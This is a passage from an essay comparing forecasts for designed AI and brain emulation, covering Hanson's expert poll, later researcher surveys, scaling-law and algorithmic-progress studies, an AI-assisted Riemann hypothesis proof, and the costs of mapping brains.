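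| Sept 2014 | Timothy Meese | Closed academic workshop | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower |
| Jan 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Closed meeting | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| Jan 2015 | Margaret Boden | – | No particular subfield | 5% | – |
| July 2015 | David Kelley | – | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster, but only in the last 2–3 years |
| Apr 2016 | Henry Kautz | – | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now beyond it | – |
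| Apr 2016 | Henry Kautz | – | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| July 2016 | Jeff Legault | – | Robotics | 5% | Faster, but only in the last 5 years |
| Sept 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | – | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | – |

Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, as in drawing up a timetable. Norvig's answer is the hardest to classify. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had become usable in twenty years, that answering deeper questions was still far off, and that search engines already far surpassed people at finding relevant pages. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) tabulates the answers but lists no number for Norvig.

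### From 5 percent to the year 2392

To turn an answer into a date, Hanson assumes that a field keeps moving at its past average rate. He calls this an outside view, a forecast made from past rates in place of a detailed plan. If a field covers a fraction p of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/p years. A person who answers in year y has already seen 20 of those years go by, so the field reaches human level in the year

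y + 20/p − 20.

An answer of 5 percent in 2012 implies 400 years in all, because 20 divided by 0.05 is 400. The remaining 380 years would end in 2392. An answer of 10 percent in the same year gives 2192. Cardie's 20 percent gives 2093, and Hall's "less than 1%" gives a date after 3993.

In 2012 Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century off, and "maybe a great many centuries". He later estimated in Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish* that, at past rates of progress, the typical subfield would need two to four centuries to reach human level, and most subfields even longer. *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy run by emulations, assumes the same rate of progress. Hanson expects designed AI to be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations arrive.

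This forecast of centuries assumes that the economy keeps growing at its present rate. Hanson ties progress in AI to economic growth, and the world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries amount to twenty doublings. If emulations arrived halfway through and made the economy double every month, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. Hanson therefore expects human-level designed AI to follow soon after emulation in calendar time, though an emulation running much faster than a human brain would experience those months as many centuries.

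### A larger survey gives a much nearer date

Most surveys ask researchers directly when AI will match people, and the usual answer is a few decades. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that this fits badly with the answers Hanson got. If fields have moved 5 or 10 percent of the way in twenty years and are not speeding up, they can't cover the rest in thirty or forty years. She listed possible explanations, including that people are too optimistic when asked directly for a date, and that Hanson's sample was too small and casual to trust. She suggested asking a larger group both kinds of question.

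Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) did so in a 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them, or 21 percent, responded. Each received a random subset of the questions. Some had to name the area they had worked in longest and how long they had worked there. They then estimated how much of the distance between software's abilities when they started and roughly human-level abilities at the area's tasks had been covered.

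AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies Hanson's arithmetic to both sets of answers, but uses each person's own number of years instead of the fixed twenty. It counts the remaining years from 2020 and assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

| Whose answers | Median years from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's poll, 2012–2017 | 372 | 2392 |
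| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the field | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years in the field | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 24 | 2044 |

The same 2016 survey also asked for a date directly. The median answer was 40 years, or 36 years from 2020, which is the same figure the extrapolation gives. This counts against the idea that asking about past progress is enough to produce a distant date, but only two medians match, and other ways of asking gave less consistent results. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task within 45 years and be able to do every job within 122 years.

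Hanson focuses on this last kind of inconsistency. In the interview with AI Impacts, he says that if computers can do everything more cheaply, they will take the jobs, so the two dates should be close. He thinks people who consider a distant subject in the abstract rely on simple theories and forget the messy details. An expert who has worked on the same hard problems for twenty years remembers the obstacles she has failed to overcome, and Hanson trusts her account of past progress more than her guess about the year AI will arrive.

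This is a reasonable argument for asking about past progress. But the researchers in the 2016 survey also answered a question about past progress in their own areas, and their answers implied a date more than three centuries earlier than the answers in Hanson's poll did.

### Weak points that critics could see at the time

Hanson asked about fifteen people, most of whom he happened to meet at events. In a 2016 review of AI forecasts, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of a group not selected by objective criteria. Grace suggested that he might have met people from subfields where progress was slow, or people who were hard to impress. She also noted that he asked in conversation and that the answers agreed with his own views. When he asked Norvig, Norvig had just heard him give a talk.

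With so few answers, small decisions about how to count them change the result. Counting the UAI group as one answer of 7.5 percent, leaving out Norvig, and counting the two answers of "already past human level" as zero years remaining gives a median of 372 years, which corresponds to Mitchell's answer of 5 percent. If Norvig's agreement with Cardie and Faltings counts as two more answers, the median drops to 239 years.

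The 2016 survey also has a selection problem, the one Hanson's rule was meant to prevent. Its respondents had published at machine learning conferences in 2015, after machine learning had become successful, and many named "machine learning" or "deep learning" as their area. None named analogical reasoning or knowledge representation. If human-level AI needs progress in such fields, the survey makes it look closer than it is. This gives Hanson some reason to prefer his own sample, despite its size.

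A more basic problem is that nobody defined the unit. A percentage of the distance to human ability is meaningful only if people agree on how to measure that distance, and there are signs that the respondents didn't. Faltings and Kautz both said that programs had reached or passed human level at constraint satisfaction twenty years earlier. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said that her field had come 10 percent of the way and was slowing down. She may have had a broader set of abilities in mind, but the question didn't specify which to consider. One of Grace's possible explanations was that the task was hopelessly difficult and the answers meaningless, which is roughly what we would expect if Sandberg and Bostrom's version of the claim were right.

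Such vagueness can greatly change the forecast. Someone who says "5 percent" may mean only "a little" and could as easily have said 10, but the second answer shortens the forecast by two centuries. Lowering an answer from 1 percent to half a percent lengthens it by two thousand years.

Leaving out fields that have already succeeded makes AI as a whole look slower than it has been. AI Impacts excluded answers of 100 percent or more from its analysis of the 2016 survey because it wanted to know how much progress remained, and it used 107 of the 111 answers. In Hanson's poll, leaving out the two answers about constraint satisfaction raises the median only from 372 to 374 years, because so many people answered 5 percent. Those two answers still matter because programs had matched people at a whole class of reasoning problems by the mid-1990s without coming close to general intelligence. This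 supports Hanson's view that success at one task is weak evidence about the rest.

Using the median subfield is also a substantial assumption. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor pointed out in June 2016 that "subfield" can mean two things. If it means a set of tasks, such as vision or language, then a general AI needs most of them, and the median is a sensible guide or even an optimistic one. If it means a technique, then one good technique can make the others obsolete, and the median technique's rate of progress hardly matters. The reviewer thought Hanson used both meanings. He also questioned the rule about judging fields as people saw them twenty years earlier. The rule protects against fads, but it also ignores what researchers have learned in those twenty years about which approaches are dead ends.

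The choice between these meanings can change the forecast by centuries. If a machine that handled language as well as a person could learn the other skills from text, progress in language alone would be enough. Cardie's answer would then imply human-level AI in 2093, within the period when Hanson expects emulation.

Hanson also assumed that fields would advance at a constant rate. If a field's rate of progress instead doubles every twenty years, and it covered 5 percent of the distance to human level between 1992 and 2012, it covers 10 percent in the next twenty years, then 20, then 40, and reaches human level in about 2080 instead of 2392. A researcher in 2012 might easily have missed the acceleration, because the field would have covered 2.1 percent of the distance in the first decade and 2.9 percent in the second, and few people could tell those apart from memory. Grace made the related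 suggestion that respondents might expect steady exponential growth and not think of it as acceleration.

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander objected to the straight line because he expected a bigger economy and more investment to speed up AI research. Hanson had argued in the book that extra funding usually buys much less than a proportionate increase in progress, but Alexander complained that the study Hanson cited for this was about crop yields and government spending on agriculture. The Bayesian Investor reviewer found that elsewhere in the book Hanson also cited a study of total research spending in 30 countries.

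In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson says that where people have measured it, progress seems to grow with about the square root of the number of researchers, which is less than proportionate but still a speed-up. A field that grows by 7 percent a year has about four times as many researchers after twenty years, so on this rule it would be moving twice as fast, as in the example above. Hanson also doubted a speed-up because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and because he expected computer hardware, which he thought drove much of the progress in AI, to improve more slowly than before. These are reasonable points, but they are a forecast about the causes of progress, which he did not ask about in his poll.

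Alexander also complained that Hanson held the two routes to different standards. Hanson set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers in favour of his own conversations, yet as far as Alexander could tell, he had not asked a single neuroscientist when brain scanning and simulation would be ready. He relied instead on his own judgement of what was plausible and on a few hopeful articles by futurists.

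The poll arguably includes one brain scientist, Meese, who studies early visual processing in humans. His 5 percent may therefore describe how well scientists understand human vision, not how well machines see. Hanson's arithmetic would then imply that this branch of brain science needs nearly four more centuries. Hanson could fairly answer that emulation needs models of cells, not a theory of vision, but he did not ask experts on modeling cells how far they had come.

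### Experience and acceleration

In February 2020, Hanson wrote to AI Impacts about the difference between the two surveys. He said he had limited his sample to people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested that they do the same with theirs. This produced the 142-year figure, which comes from only eight people. It is about four times the figure for the whole 2016 sample, so seniority seems to explain a good part of the gap, but it is still well under half of 372.

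Hanson thinks that long experience makes people better judges, because they have seen many impressive demonstrations lead to less than everyone hoped. He learned this himself. Hanson, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, recalls that in 1983 he quit graduate school in physics because AI demonstrations had convinced him that machines were close to outthinking people. (He gives about 2150 as his median date there, which is much earlier than the poll implies.)

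AI Impacts offers another explanation, that most of the progress was recent. Someone who joined a field in 2011 and answered in 2016 was averaging over five years, while a veteran was averaging over twenty. If progress sped up around 2011, both could have been accurate, and the newcomer's figure would be the better guide for as long as the new pace lasted. The survey doesn't show whether this explanation or Hanson's is right. But Grace and colleagues found that senior and junior researchers gave about the same dates when asked directly, which is odd if experience had taught the senior ones that AI was much further away.

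Hanson's own poll contains evidence of a change in the pace of progress. The people who saw no acceleration all answered in 2012, while the four who saw it answered in 2014 or later. From July 2015 on, everyone whose view of the pace Hanson recorded said that it had increased. Kelley, Kautz and Legault put the start of the acceleration between about 2011 and 2013. Four people are too few to establish a trend, and Meese and Rossi reported a slowdown in the same period. But extrapolation fails if the way a field makes progress has changed. Hanson accepts this, and told AI Impacts, "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant."

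In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and 10 percent said it had been faster in the first. Their median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing one three-year period with the next.

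## The opposing case that AI became an engineering problem

Some people in Hanson's poll had noticed progress speeding up at about the time deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was taking off. Critics of the emulation supporters' reply think deep learning reversed the roles of emulation and designed AI. In their view, designed AI has become an engineering problem because its developers have techniques that work on a small scale and keep working as they spend more on them, while emulation researchers are still looking for techniques to scale.

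### Training without a theory of thought

Developers train a neural network without writing down how it should think. The network is a long formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In a language model, the formula takes a passage of text and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. For each prediction, the training program calculates a loss, a score that is lower when the token that actually comes next was given a higher probability. It then nudges each parameter to lower the loss slightly, and repeats this for billions of tokens. If some arithmetic helps to predict the text, training tends to produce parameters that do arithmetic, even though nobody programmed in the rules. The developers may be unable to explain how the parameters do it.

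This resembles Hanson's porting argument, in which people need to understand a brain's small parts but not the whole. Developers likewise understand every unit of a neural network, because they wrote the rule it follows, but they often can't say why the whole network works. Emulation copies the organisation of a particular brain, which somebody has to measure in great detail. Developers who train a network instead find its organisation by repeated correction, for which they need many examples and a way to score the results.

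The porting comparison contrasts copying an existing program with writing a new one, but training is neither. If people can produce intelligence by copying a brain without having a theory of intelligence, they may be able to do the same by training a model. Emulation would then lose its apparent special advantage.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known statement of this view. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use more computing power have far outperformed methods built on human knowledge. He argues that the available computing power hardly changes within one research project, so researchers improve their systems by adding what they know about the subject. This helps at first, but the gains eventually stop. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, the available power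 grows many times over, and simpler methods that can use it overtake theirs.

His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from games the programs played against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical systems that used less of this knowledge and more computation.

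Sutton and Hanson both think that the contents of a mind are enormously complicated and that no simple principle will replace them. Hanson infers that people will have to accumulate the detail tool by tool, which could take centuries. Sutton infers that people should stop trying to supply the detail themselves and build only methods that can find it. If training can collect what Hanson calls "a mass of capable detail", he may be right about what intelligence consists of but wrong about how long designed AI will take.

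Sutton's essay selects successes and does not count the cases in which more computing achieved little. People also had to invent the methods that won. He mentions that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small detector to every part of an image. Convolution is a human idea about images. His lesson is mainly about which ideas work best in the long run, and it does not settle how many more of them AI needs.

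### How performance improves with computing power

A year later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how reliably one such method improves. The researchers trained many transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased model size, data and computing power together. Varying the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

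For a model of the best size for its budget, with enough data, the relation between the loss L and the computing power C used in training is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050,

where C₀ is about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 0.001 petaflop-days. Dividing C₀ by 0.001 gives 3.1 × 10¹¹, and raising that to the power 0.050 gives a loss of 3.75. With a thousand times as much computing power, or 1 petaflop-day, the loss is 2.66. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so the typical probability rises from about 2.3 percent to about 7 percent.

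The thousandfold increase cuts the loss by only 29 percent, and halving it would take about a million times as much computing power, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Scaling is therefore a very expensive way to improve a model, but its results are predictable. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers can estimate how much a larger training run will help before they pay for it.

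Sandberg and Bostrom complained in 2008 that AI had no clear metric of how far it was from success. Scaling laws partly provide one. Developers can now measure progress by a model's loss, which falls at a known rate as models are scaled up, but nobody knows what loss corresponds to human ability. Developers also can't tell from a forecast of the loss which new skills a model will gain.

The laws have limits even as forecasts of loss. Taken literally, the formula above says that enough computing would bring the loss to zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) uses a later formula,

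L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted this formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times the computing power. The predictions got worse as the gap widened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats scaling laws as local empirical models and not as universal theorems.

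### The road not taken

In his 2026 essay *Lena, or the road not taken*, Mikhail Belkin compares this success with progress in brain measurement. He grants that the emulation supporters' view was reasonable in 2000, when designed AI seemed to be several conceptual breakthroughs away and brain mapping had a long but plausible route from worm to fly, fish, mouse and human. A quarter of a century later, brain mapping has reached a complete connectome of a fruit fly, while machines write reports and software. Belkin thinks AI researchers found that they could grow intelligence, rather than engineer it from first principles, by using "nearly the same methods that were available in 2000" at a far larger scale.

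He adds that nobody needs to simulate a human being to distil what human beings do. This helps explain why training needs much less precision than scanning. People have already written down a vast amount of what they know, and a language model can learn from it even though much of it is careless or wrong. No such public record exists for a brain, so an emulation project has to extract everything from tissue.

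Designed AI has attracted far more investment than brain mapping, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of money. Belkin also makes a strong claim about methods. If people could have built today's systems with the ideas of 2000, designed AI was already an engineering problem then, and nearly everyone misclassified it. If the systems needed important later ideas, then without those ideas they could have appeared decades later or not at all.

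### How much of the gain came from ideas

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much of the progress came from better algorithms and how much from more computing power. They fitted a scaling law to results from about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, adding a term for each model's date to capture how much less computing power newer models need to reach the same score. They found that the requirement halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as 22,000 times more computing power. Over the same period, the computing power developers used grew about a millionfold, which by Kaplan's formula is enough to halve the loss.

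They then used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Scaling up models and data accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance, and better algorithms for 5 to 40 percent, depending on which pair of models they compared. Scaling accounted for 89 percent of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM, an older type of network, and OpenAI's GPT-3. But developers usually introduced better algorithms and larger budgets together, so statistics can't fully separate their effects. The method also counts cleaner training data as a better algorithm.

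In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference, far short of 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared architectures at several scales. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can compare any token in a passage directly with earlier ones. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage kept growing with scale. The researchers extended this trend to the computing budgets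 of 2023 and estimated that language models had become about 3,360 times more efficient than the LSTM. The table gives shares of the logarithm of that figure because gains in efficiency multiply.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

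The second row refers to a correction to advice from Kaplan and colleagues. They had recommended spending most of any extra computing power on larger models, but later researchers found that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion.

On this account, a single idea, the transformer, produced most of the measured gain, although it would have produced much less without large budgets. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a gain of about 7 times, or a fifth of all algorithmic progress, but their interval ran from 3 to 46 times. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest a bigger role for the transformer than the statistics do. However, they depend on a very long extrapolation, because the largest transformer trained had 29 million parameters. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review for Epoch AI, Ho criticizes an earlier version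 of the work for "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. He also accepts that his own paper's method might overstate the rate of progress by as much as nine times.

In another small experiment, data accounted for more of the progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 post on Dwarkesh Patel's blog, describes training models with every combination of the published recipes and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. Much of the work on data was extracting and filtering web pages, which is much closer to engineering than to insight. But the post warns that small models benefit unusually from clean data, and that the main value of new model designs may have been to let developers use more computing power. Very large training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and many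 innovations prevent that.

These studies don't support Belkin's "nearly the same methods" without qualification, since the transformer dates from 2017. They don't support Hanson either, because he expected progress to come from many small innovations and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gains in efficiency were very lumpy. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may likewise depend on "fundamentally new architectures", which sounds much like a problem of insight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding but suggests that researchers may have developed ideas that suit large budgets because budgets were growing, and might have looked for different ideas if they had had less computing power.

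The figures also give a rough estimate of how much time the transformer saved. Ho and colleagues estimate that computing budgets doubled about every six months. A 352-fold increase is about eight and a half doublings, so developers without the transformer might have reached the performance of 2023 about four years late, a modest delay for lacking the most important idea in the field. This assumes that budgets could have kept doubling and that LSTMs would have kept improving along the measured curve, and both assumptions are doubtful. LSTMs may also handle long passages worse than a short test shows.

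Emulation researchers can sometimes make up for missing understanding with extra detail and computing power, and developers of designed AI seem able to do something similar. A developer who lacks a better architecture can often train a larger model with the old one. This works only if some known method improves with scale, and AI researchers in 2000 did not know that they had such a method.

### Researchers who still expect missing ideas

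Some of the people most closely associated with scaling think it will not be enough. Ilya Sutskever co-authored the 2012 paper that helped start the deep learning boom, and he later co-founded OpenAI. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his division of recent history into an age of research from 2012, an age of scaling from about 2020, and a second age of research that starts in 2026. If he is right, designed AI again needs ideas. But the first age of research lasted about eight years, and a second of similar length would be a short wait by the standards of Hanson's poll.

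Sutton is also looking for a new approach. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They call training on synthetic data, which AI systems generate, "a big mistake". This is consistent with Sutton's 2019 essay, in which he asked for systems that can discover as people do, not systems that contain what people have discovered. A language model trained on human writing contains a great deal of what people have discovered. So the critics can't cite Sutton in support of the claim that scaling up language models is enough.

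In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) notes that AI companies pay for special training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if the companies were close to a system that learns as a person does, since it could pick up these skills on the job. This is good evidence that companies lacked such a system in 2025, but it doesn't show that they need one to match human performance, because teaching one skill after another is slow and costly but takes no new idea.

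Sutskever and Sutton know the field as well as anyone, but both have founded companies that depend on there being something left to find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a broader sample, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Some were asked how much AI progress would have suffered if the previous decade had had only half as much of any one of five inputs. They thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and that less researcher effort and less progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least. The differences were not large, however, and Grace and colleagues took the results as evidence against the idea that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. So many people answered 0 or 100 percent that some had probably misunderstood the question.

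### The Riemann hypothesis

All of this assumes that people supply ideas and computers then exploit them. Armstrong and Sotala assumed the same in 2012, when they used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could schedule. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude.

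The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies that the proof is correct. Mathematicians had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

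It is less clear how much of the insight came from a machine. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he started the search in an easier setting and steered it towards one that might let him combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Gary Marcus (2026) stresses that the work took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and thinks that current AI could not have done it alone. He may be right about this proof. But human guidance played a much smaller part in the several hundred mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. Most came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

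We can therefore no longer safely assume that money spent on computing can't produce insight. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power he used, so nobody outside Anthropic knows what it cost. The work also took his own time and skill.

Being able to pay for an insight does not make it possible to predict when it will arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls the announcement a huge surprise, even after October's results. In the 2023 survey, researchers had given AI even odds of solving a problem of this kind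 within 27 years, and it took three. Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody could schedule the proof, but recent forecasts erred by predicting too late a date, which weakens the emulation supporters' case. If AI systems can produce ideas, the ideas that designed AI still lacks may arrive sooner than the past record of human researchers suggests.

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. By contrast, as Armstrong and Sotala noted, nobody can say exactly what AI is missing. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to extend to anything people can definitely test, including ways of improving AI. Developers can test a new training method by using it and measuring the loss. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that the ideas that matter most at large scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, so finding the next one may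 require many expensive training runs.

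## Whether scanning and tracing a brain is a matter of scale

Scanning should be the part of brain emulation most like engineering. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge published a map of a worm's roughly 300 neurons in 1986, so people have known how to map a small nervous system for forty years. If copying a brain is an engineering problem, mapping a larger one should take more microscopes, computers and staff, but no new insight.

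### From a brain to a stack of images

Technicians first perfuse the brain with chemicals that stop it decaying, then stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible to an electron microscope. The chemicals soak into tissue slowly, so labs usually work with pieces about a millimetre thick. Zanichelli and colleagues note that bigger brains are harder to cut cleanly into such slabs. Labs are also still working out how to stain a whole mouse brain evenly. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), the abstract of a Harvard project that the US National Institutes of Health is funding, lists whole-brain staining among the advances that a complete mouse map will require.

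The next step is fine slicing. Some labs cut all the sections before photographing them, while others photograph the face of a block, shave off a thin layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and photograph the new face. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives finer resolution in depth, but over long runs the surface becomes uneven and technicians have to stop and flatten it. A lost or damaged section leaves a gap in every neuron that passed through it.

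The speed of imaging depends on how many voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, the brain contains. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, which is 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres a side. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. They record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but only 100 to 200 million on average, because they stand idle during maintenance and sample changes. At the higher average, twenty of them would need

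5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (20 × 2 × 10⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. An advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse's, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out that scanning one this way would take about 190,000 microscope-years. That is an enormous job, but it is engineering in the plainest sense, since anyone who can run one microscope knows what a thousand more would do.

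Storing the images is a similar problem. At two bytes per voxel, images of a mouse brain fill about one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, and those of a human brain fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, each of which is a thousand exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of about 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025. The best compression methods shrink the images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the images of a human brain to about 20 exabytes. Moving the compressed data from the microscopes within a year would require about 5 terabits per second, well within what large data centres already handle.

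Software then has to line up neighbouring images so that each nerve fibre continues from one to the next. Poor alignment is a leading cause of tracing errors. Machine learning has improved this step too, and in some datasets only 0.06 percent of image pairs remain misaligned.

### From images to a wiring diagram

Segmentation, the tracing step, is harder to scale because small errors accumulate along a fibre. Suppose sections are 20 nanometres thick and the software loses track of a fibre at one section in 100,000. An axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) crosses 50,000 sections in a millimetre, so the software has a 61 percent chance of following it that far without a mistake. Over a centimetre, the chance is 0.7 percent. Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, borrows the phrase "tyranny of scale" for this problem in *A Guide to Brain Emulation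 Models*.

The software makes two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge joins parts of different neurons. A proofreader takes 20 to 30 minutes to correct a fly neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a large neuron in a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours, and that covers only the nearby branches of its axon. At the $10 an hour that labs pay outsourced proofreaders, correcting the mouse neuron costs about $400.

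In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published the most ambitious map of mammalian brain tissue, covering a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The tissue holds more than 100,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. People had fully proofread only about 1,700 of the neurons, or close to 2 percent. A map of a comparable piece of human cortex, published a year earlier, had 104 proofread neurons out of about 16,000 cells.

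A cubic millimetre is a five-hundredth of a mouse brain. Schons puts the cost of the MICrONS dataset at $100 million, most of it for the map and the rest for recordings of the living tissue. At that rate a whole mouse brain would cost $50 billion, and nearly all of its neurons would still be unchecked. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, published a lower estimate for a finished map. According to Schons's summary in *Building Brains on a Computer*, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and the work could take 17 years. Almost all of the money would pay people to correct the software's errors, and little would go to imaging, the step that most obviously scales.

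### What a neuron costs

The fall in the price of mapping each neuron looks encouraging. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100. Schons puts the fruit fly in between, at about $214. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same research, projects a price of about $1 by 2030. The price per neuron matters so much because the number of neurons rises steeply between species, from about 70 million in a mouse to about 86 billion in a human.

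| Price per neuron | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

At $100 a neuron, a mouse map would cost somewhat less than the Human Genome Project or the James Webb Space Telescope, which Schons puts at about $10 billion. A human map would cost more than any government would consider spending. At $1 a neuron, a mouse map would cost about as much as an ordinary large grant. A human map would be a national project, but cheaper than the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $300 billion in today's money.

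A falling line on a chart makes the historical figures look more reliable than they are. They come from different animals, and the small neurons of worms, flies and young fish are much easier to trace than a mammal's. According to E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping methods, a mouse brain is about 6,500 times larger than a fly's but has only about 500 times as many neurons. Each mouse neuron therefore comes with about thirteen times as much tissue to image and trace. Schons accordingly puts the present price for rodents at about $1,000 or more, which puts the mouse in the first row of the table rather than the second. The zebrafish figure was also an estimate, because proofreading was still under way when Zanichelli and colleagues gave it.

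The $1 projection does not come from extending the past trend. The price fell 165-fold between 1986 and 2025, halving about every five years. At that pace, another hundredfold fall would take until about 2060. Most of the improvement came after 2010, so the recent pace is faster, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that nobody can yet draw a reliable trend line for reconstruction methods, because projects differ in image quality, computing power and what they count as finished.

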